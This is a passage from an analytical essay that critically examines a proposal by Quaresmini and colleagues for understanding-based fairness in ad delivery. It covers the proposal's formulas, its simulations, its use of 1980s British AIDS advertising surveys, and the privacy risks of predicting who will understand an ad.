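There may be nobody to blame when a concept is missing. Fricker allows that power can operate through a whole society without anyone exercising it, though she also insists that people can be at fault for harm they did not intend. No platform could have been responsible for the lack of a name for sexual harassment in 1974. But a platform that rejected the group's ad for the speak-out in 1975 because it contained the word "sexual" would have helped keep that name from the women who needed it.

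## Can understanding be built into the delivery rule?

Ad platforms already estimate how likely each person is to click on an ad. They might also estimate how likely each person is to understand it, and use that estimate when choosing who sees it. Quaresmini and colleagues have worked out how platforms could do this. They start from a model by Baumann and colleagues, in which a platform shows a job ad whenever the expected income from a click exceeds what it could earn by showing something else. They then add a fairness rule based on understanding and a penalty for leaving people out or confusing them.

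### A rule based on understanding

A person's uptake probability for an ad, ρ, is the chance that she would understand it if she saw it. It depends on the ad as well as the reader. The woman who sells cakes from her kitchen might have a ρ of 0.2 for an ad addressed to "entrepreneurs" and 0.8 for one that asks whether she sells things she makes at home.

The new rule is called equality of hermeneutical opportunity. Let d = 1 for people who see the ad and d = 0 for everyone else. The rule requires this fraction to be the same in each group:

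sum of (d × ρ) ÷ sum of ρ

The rule divides the number of people in a group who can be expected to see and understand the ad by the number who would understand it if the whole group saw it, and requires the result to be the same for every group. This is equality of opportunity with understanding in place of clicking. Quaresmini and colleagues call delivery hermeneutically fair if it satisfies both this rule and parity of exposure.

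The new rule forbids some ad deliveries that parity of exposure allows. In the earlier audience of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 400 of the women had a 70% chance of understanding the grants ad and the other 600 had a 20% chance. Suppose the platform shows the ad to 400 of those 600 women and to 400 men chosen at random. Parity of exposure holds, but only about 80 women understand the ad, which is 20% of the 400 who would have understood it if everyone had seen it. About 280 men understand it, or 40% of the 700 who would have.

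A platform could unintentionally choose such an audience if people who misread the ad were more likely to click on it. A loan ad that looks like a grant ad will attract people who think they won't have to repay the money.

### Random delivery still passes

The new rule allows the original grants example, in which the platform showed the ad to 40% of each group, and 160 women and 280 men understood it. If the platform chose people at random, the 160 women were 40% of the 400 women who could have understood the ad, and the 280 men were 40% of the 700 men who could have. These fractions are equal, so the delivery passes both tests and is hermeneutically fair by the paper's definition.

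Random delivery passes this test regardless of the uptake probabilities, just as it passes equality of opportunity regardless of the click rates. If the platform shows the ad to everybody, both fractions equal 1.

Quaresmini and colleagues present the rule as a way to ensure that groups "can equally make sense of the ad content", and say that meeting it means redesigning ads. The formula requires neither equal understanding nor redesign, and redesign may not change the result. If a clearer ad doubled every woman's chance of understanding it, the numerator and denominator of the women's fraction would both double, leaving the fraction unchanged.

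The rule can also forbid delivery that closes the gap in understanding. If the platform shows the ad to the 400 women most likely to understand it, 280 women understand it, the same number as men. The rule forbids this because those 280 are 70% of the women who could have understood the ad, compared with 40% for men. There is a case for forbidding this delivery, since it shuts out 600 women, but the rule's supporters may not expect the rule to prohibit an equal result.

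An auditor could detect the original gap by instead dividing the number who understand the ad by the number who see it, which gives 40% for women and 70% for men. A platform could equalise these rates by choosing women who already find the ad easy. But suppose the platform also had to satisfy parity of exposure and equality of hermeneutical opportunity. Equal exposure and equal understanding among viewers together mean that the same share of each whole group sees and understands the ad. Equality of hermeneutical opportunity then holds only if the two groups have the same average uptake probability to begin with. Choosing a different audience can't change those averages, so somebody would have to change the ad.

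That combination comes much closer to what Quaresmini and colleagues want. Like parity of exposure, it would still need a minimum number of impressions. An advertiser could also comply by making the ad harder for men to understand, which would be another form of levelling down.

### Putting a price on misunderstanding

The other part of the proposal works through costs. If the platform shows someone the ad, the cost is

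−θρ + ω(1 − ρ)

where θ is a reward for successful uptake and ω is a penalty for failed uptake. If the platform does not show it, the cost is a fixed exclusion penalty, ξ. A further number, γ, sets how much all this matters compared with money. The platform then chooses the audience that gives it the largest total of income minus γ times the cost.

As before, α is what the platform earns from a click, p is the chance of a click and β is the value of showing something else. Showing the ad is worth αp + γθρ − γω(1 − ρ), and not showing it is worth β − γξ. Without any fairness constraint, the platform therefore shows the ad when

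p ≥ [β − γξ + γω(1 − ρ) − γθρ] ÷ α

If γ is zero, this is the old threshold, β ÷ α. The new terms lower the threshold when leaving someone out is harmful or when she is likely to understand, and raise it when she is likely to misunderstand.

How far they move it depends on the values. In most of the main simulations, α is 0.2, γ is 0.01, ω is 0.01 and ξ is 0.2. Group a has an average uptake probability of 0.4 and a θ of 0.05. Group b has an average of 0.7 and a θ of 0.1, and is more expensive to reach. For a person with average uptake, the thresholds work out as follows:

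| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Value of showing something else (β) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Threshold without the new terms | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Change due to the exclusion penalty | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| Change due to uptake | −0.1 points | −0.3 points |
| New threshold | 13.9% | 23.7% |

Most of the change comes from the exclusion penalty, which is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on understanding. Uptake has little effect, since lowering group b's average uptake from 0.7 to 0.3 would raise its threshold only from 23.7% to 23.9%. For an average member of group b, the penalty for misunderstanding would have to be ninety times larger before the new terms gave the platform any reason to withhold the ad.

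The effect on delivery is small too. Under the click probabilities that Baumann and colleagues assumed, which these simulations reuse, the share of group a who see the ad rises from about 9.0% to 9.4%, and the share of group b from 6.7% to 7.0%. With these values, the proposal in practice slightly encourages the platform to show the ad to more people, because leaving someone out costs it 0.002, a hundredth of what it earns from a click.

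Larger values would make uptake matter more, but that would not always help, because the formula favours people who are already likely to understand the ad. If two groups cost the same to reach and had the same rewards and penalties, the group that found the ad harder to understand would see less of it. A designer could correct for this by giving that group a larger reward, since learning the concept may be worth more to people who lack it. In the main simulations, however, the larger reward usually goes to group b, which understands the ad better.

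The formula also rewards understanding regardless of what the ad says. A checklist that makes ordinary tiredness look like ADHD may be clear, so its readers would have a high ρ, and the platform would earn a reward each time it misled one of them. The burglar alarm ad with the young Black man is also easy to understand. The model suits ads that contain something worth knowing, and somebody would first have to decide which ads those are.

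It also can't represent repetition. Each person either sees the ad or doesn't, so twelve showings count the same as one, even though Quaresmini and colleagues define distortion partly by repeated exposure. The additions they would like to make include multiple ads and feedback over time.

### What the simulations found

Quaresmini and colleagues simulated four scenarios. One varied the cost of reaching group b, two varied that group's reward for understanding and its penalty for misunderstanding, and the last varied the exclusion penalty for everyone. They ran each setting 100 times with new click and uptake probabilities. They compared an unconstrained platform with one that had to satisfy parity of exposure, equality of opportunity or equality of hermeneutical opportunity, imposing each rule separately.

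The constrained platforms achieved about 98% to 100% of what the unconstrained one did. Equality of opportunity caused the largest loss, up to about 2%. In the earlier simulations by Baumann and colleagues, that rule could cause almost no loss when women clicked less than men. The two results don't contradict each other, because here the groups have the same range of click probabilities.

These percentages measure income minus a weighted penalty for misunderstanding and exclusion. They also depend on the very small value of γ. When Quaresmini and colleagues raised it, the constraints reduced this total by more.

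Without a constraint, the platform consistently showed the ad to a larger share of group a than of group b. The gap exceeded ten percentage points when group b became expensive to reach. That is slightly more than the stated values imply, since only about 9.4% of group a should see the ad on average and the gap can't be larger than that share, but chance may explain the difference. Each of the three constraints brought the gap close to zero.

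This result supports the defenders of distributive fairness. The unconstrained platform penalized exclusion but still left out the group that was expensive to reach, so a platform that gives understanding a little weight still needs a rule about fair shares.

A platform that gives understanding more weight still needs a constraint on exposure. As γ rose, the gap in exposure between the groups grew unless a constraint limited it, and the platform could end up showing the ad mostly to one group. The threshold explains why. With the values in the table and γ at 0.16, the platform gains by showing the ad to everyone in group a, even people who will never click, but it shows the ad to only about 15% of group b because space on their screens is worth more. With γ at 0.27, everyone in both groups would see it.

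Quaresmini and colleagues repeated the simulations with group a understanding the ad better, at 80% against 30%, and with both groups averaging 70% or 40%. The size of the exposure gap changed, but the comparison between the rules was similar each time, so the results depend less on one guess about uptake. This also fits the thresholds, which suggest that price mostly determines the results.

### The AIDS advertising surveys

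Quaresmini and colleagues used surveys that the British government commissioned to evaluate its AIDS advertising as evidence that real ads fail people in these ways. According to The National Archives' *AIDS Advertising Evaluation*, interviewers spoke to adults in their homes across England and Wales in 1986 and 1987, and to gay people in pubs and clubs. No algorithm chose who saw these ads, so the surveys can only show what advertising does in general.

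The data do not include sexual orientation, so Quaresmini and colleagues grouped 3,199 people by the sex of the partners they reported over the previous year. Of these, 1,102 reported at least one same-sex partner and 2,097 reported only opposite-sex partners. People counted as exposed if they had got information from at least one listed source, such as television, leaflets or conversations with friends. By this measure, 19.9% of the same-sex group and 5.8% of the opposite-sex group were exposed.

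Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but the way the surveys recruited people might. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, lists the size of each sample, and the four pub and club samples match four versions of the questionnaire almost exactly. Of the 1,102 people in the same-sex group, 974 answered those versions, compared with only 14 of the 2,097 in the other group. Comparing the two groups therefore comes close to comparing people interviewed in gay venues with people interviewed at home, using different questionnaires.

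Some of the difference may still be real. Norman Fowler, the minister who ran the campaign, told a public inquiry that the government was helping voluntary bodies to reach gay men and people who injected drugs, alongside its advertising for the general public (*Written statement of Lord Norman Fowler*, 2021). But the surveys cannot separate the effect of that work from the effect of interviewing people in a gay club, where there may have been more leaflets and talk about AIDS.

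The exposure figures are also surprisingly low. The government planned to send a leaflet to all 23 million households in the country. Fowler quotes a report by the British Market Research Bureau, the firm that gathered the survey data. The report put "proven recall" of the advertising at 78% to 87% in various groups. The share of people who had recently seen, heard or read anything about AIDS rose from 44% to 94% over the year. The 5.8% is therefore not the share of heterosexual people whom the campaign reached. Another table in the paper by Quaresmini and colleagues lists 860 of 909 people as exposed, which is hard to reconcile with 341 of 3,199.

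Quaresmini and colleagues also examined whether people had changed their behaviour by having fewer partners and using condoms. Of those classed as exposed, 21% had done both, compared with 26% of the others. They describe this as consistent with saturation, where additional advertising has no further effect. But the exposed group contained just 34 people, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.572). The comparison also has only two levels of exposure, so it cannot show whether the effect of advertising levels off.

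Most of the answers about behaviour are missing. In the sample for this analysis, 97% of the opposite-sex group and 91% of the same-sex group have no answer about condoms. That leaves 109 people who answered, yet the comparison includes 159, all of whom should have answered.

The evidence for distortion comes mainly from a question about whether newspapers had been "too sensational" in reporting AIDS. People's answers did not differ clearly by exposure (p = 0.824). They were related to worry, but worry did not fall steadily as agreement rose. Of those who strongly disagreed that the reporting was too sensational, 67% were worried about AIDS, compared with 42% of those who tended to disagree, 37% of those who tended to agree and 45% of those who strongly agreed. As Quaresmini and colleagues point out, people who were already calm may have found the coverage overblown. The question was also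 about newspapers' reporting, not the government's ads.

The most promising finding is that people gave different answers about the risk of AIDS when a question mentioned "people who need blood transfusions" than when it mentioned haemophiliacs. The difference was small but statistically clear in both groups. Wording may affect whether people recognise a risk, but the two phrases also describe different patients. Many haemophiliacs had caught the virus from blood products such as Factor VIII, a clotting treatment, so someone who had followed the news might reasonably have given different answers.

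Quaresmini and colleagues present all these patterns as illustrations, not proof, and acknowledge that the surveys did not measure uptake directly. The surveys give no reason to prefer 40% and 70% to any other pair of numbers.

### Measuring uptake

Researchers can measure exposure and understanding separately. *An exploratory review of HIV prevention mass media campaigns* describes a 2008 campaign aimed at men who have sex with men. In a survey, 45% of the men said they had seen it, and 64% of those correctly identified its subject. So only about 29% both reported seeing the campaign and knew what it was about. Exposure figures can therefore miss large gaps in even basic understanding.

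Quaresmini and colleagues outline a more demanding study. Researchers would assign people, regardless of their personal characteristics, to see an ad not at all, a little or repeatedly. Those who saw it would get either a neutral or a skewed version. Everyone would then explain the main message, apply it to an imaginary case and restate it in their own words (known as teach-back). The researchers would combine each person's answers into a score between 0 and 1 to estimate that person's ρ.

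For the grants ad, the imaginary case could be a woman who sells cakes from her kitchen. A reader who can repeat that the agency supports entrepreneurs, but thinks this woman could not apply, has not understood who is eligible. Some people will already know about the grants without seeing the ad, so comparing people who saw it with people who didn't would show how much it added.

A score of 0.6 might mean that someone understood most of the ad, which is not the same as a 60% chance of understanding it. People also read more attentively in a study than when scrolling through a feed, so the scores would probably overstate how well people understand ads in ordinary use.

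The study could also help set the rewards and penalties, for example by showing what people fail to recognise when they aren't shown the ad. But no experiment can determine how much income a platform should give up so that one more person understands something. That is a value judgement, and a platform that made it alone would have good reason to choose a γ close to zero.

### Clicks are a poor substitute

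A platform could not test everyone in an audience, so it would have to predict uptake from what it already records, such as clicks, repeated engagement and what people do after clicking. These records may reveal little about understanding. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about a privacy policy and decided whether to agree to it. When they were free to agree whatever their score, 96.9% of those who met the standard for comprehension agreed, as did 97.3% of those who fell short, so nobody could have told from the agreements who had understood. Agreeing to a policy is more of a habit than clicking on an ad, so behavior may be a better guide to understanding in advertising.

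Clicks are also rare. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that four ads on X meant to get people to follow an account received 296 clicks from 28,582 impressions, or about 1%. A platform that relied on clicks would have almost no information about the other 99% of impressions.

Clicks also depend on things other than understanding. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a review of research, describes a study in which Facebook ads matched to people's interests got more clicks than ads that were not personalised, but ads also matched to their age, gender and location got fewer. People may have found the extra matching intrusive, but it seems unlikely to have made the ads harder to understand.

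If a platform used click probabilities as its estimates of ρ, equality of hermeneutical opportunity would reduce to equality of opportunity, because the formulas are otherwise identical. The platform could then report that it was distributing understanding fairly when it had measured only clicks. Quaresmini and colleagues warn that a system built on poor proxies could make misunderstandings worse while appearing accurate by its own measures.

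Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them, and platforms often lack this information, as Corpus and Koenecke found with Google's users of unknown gender. Auditors sometimes infer people's race or sex instead. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows how to adjust for the resulting errors, which can make a gap in understanding look smaller. Suppose true uptake is 40% among women and 70% among men, the two groups are the same size, and an auditor mislabels a random fifth of each. She will find uptake of about 46% and 64%, a gap of 18 points instead of the true 30.

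### The risks of predicting who will understand

A system that predicts who will understand an ad also predicts who won't. An honest agency could use this to send those people a clearer version, but a lender with an expensive loan could use it to find people who won't notice the interest rate. Quaresmini and colleagues recognise that their framework could encourage intrusive profiling and manipulation, and say that it is not ready for use on real platforms.

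Platforms can already cause some of this harm. If the people who misread the loan ad are the ones who click on it, a system that optimizes for clicks will show it to them even without an estimate of understanding. An explicit estimate could help a regulator detect this. But it would also let an advertiser deliberately target confused readers, and people labelled as unlikely to understand might stop receiving ads about anything complicated, such as a pension or a clinical trial.

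Even well-meant predictions about what people will understand could narrow what they see. A system that gave each person the version they were most likely to understand would tend to choose familiar ideas. Average comprehension might rise while some groups did worse, and people would have less chance to read the same message in more than one way. The most useful message for Carmita Wood contained a term she had never heard, so a system that avoided unfamiliar terms might have kept it from her.

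Quaresmini and colleagues ask for strict limits on data collection, controls on sensitive information and regular checks of the predictions. These safeguards matter only if a platform uses predicted understanding to choose who sees an ad. An agency that wants to find out whether women and men understand its grants ad equally well needs the average for each group, not a prediction for each person. It can get those averages by testing the ad on volunteers, without the platform learning anything new about its users.
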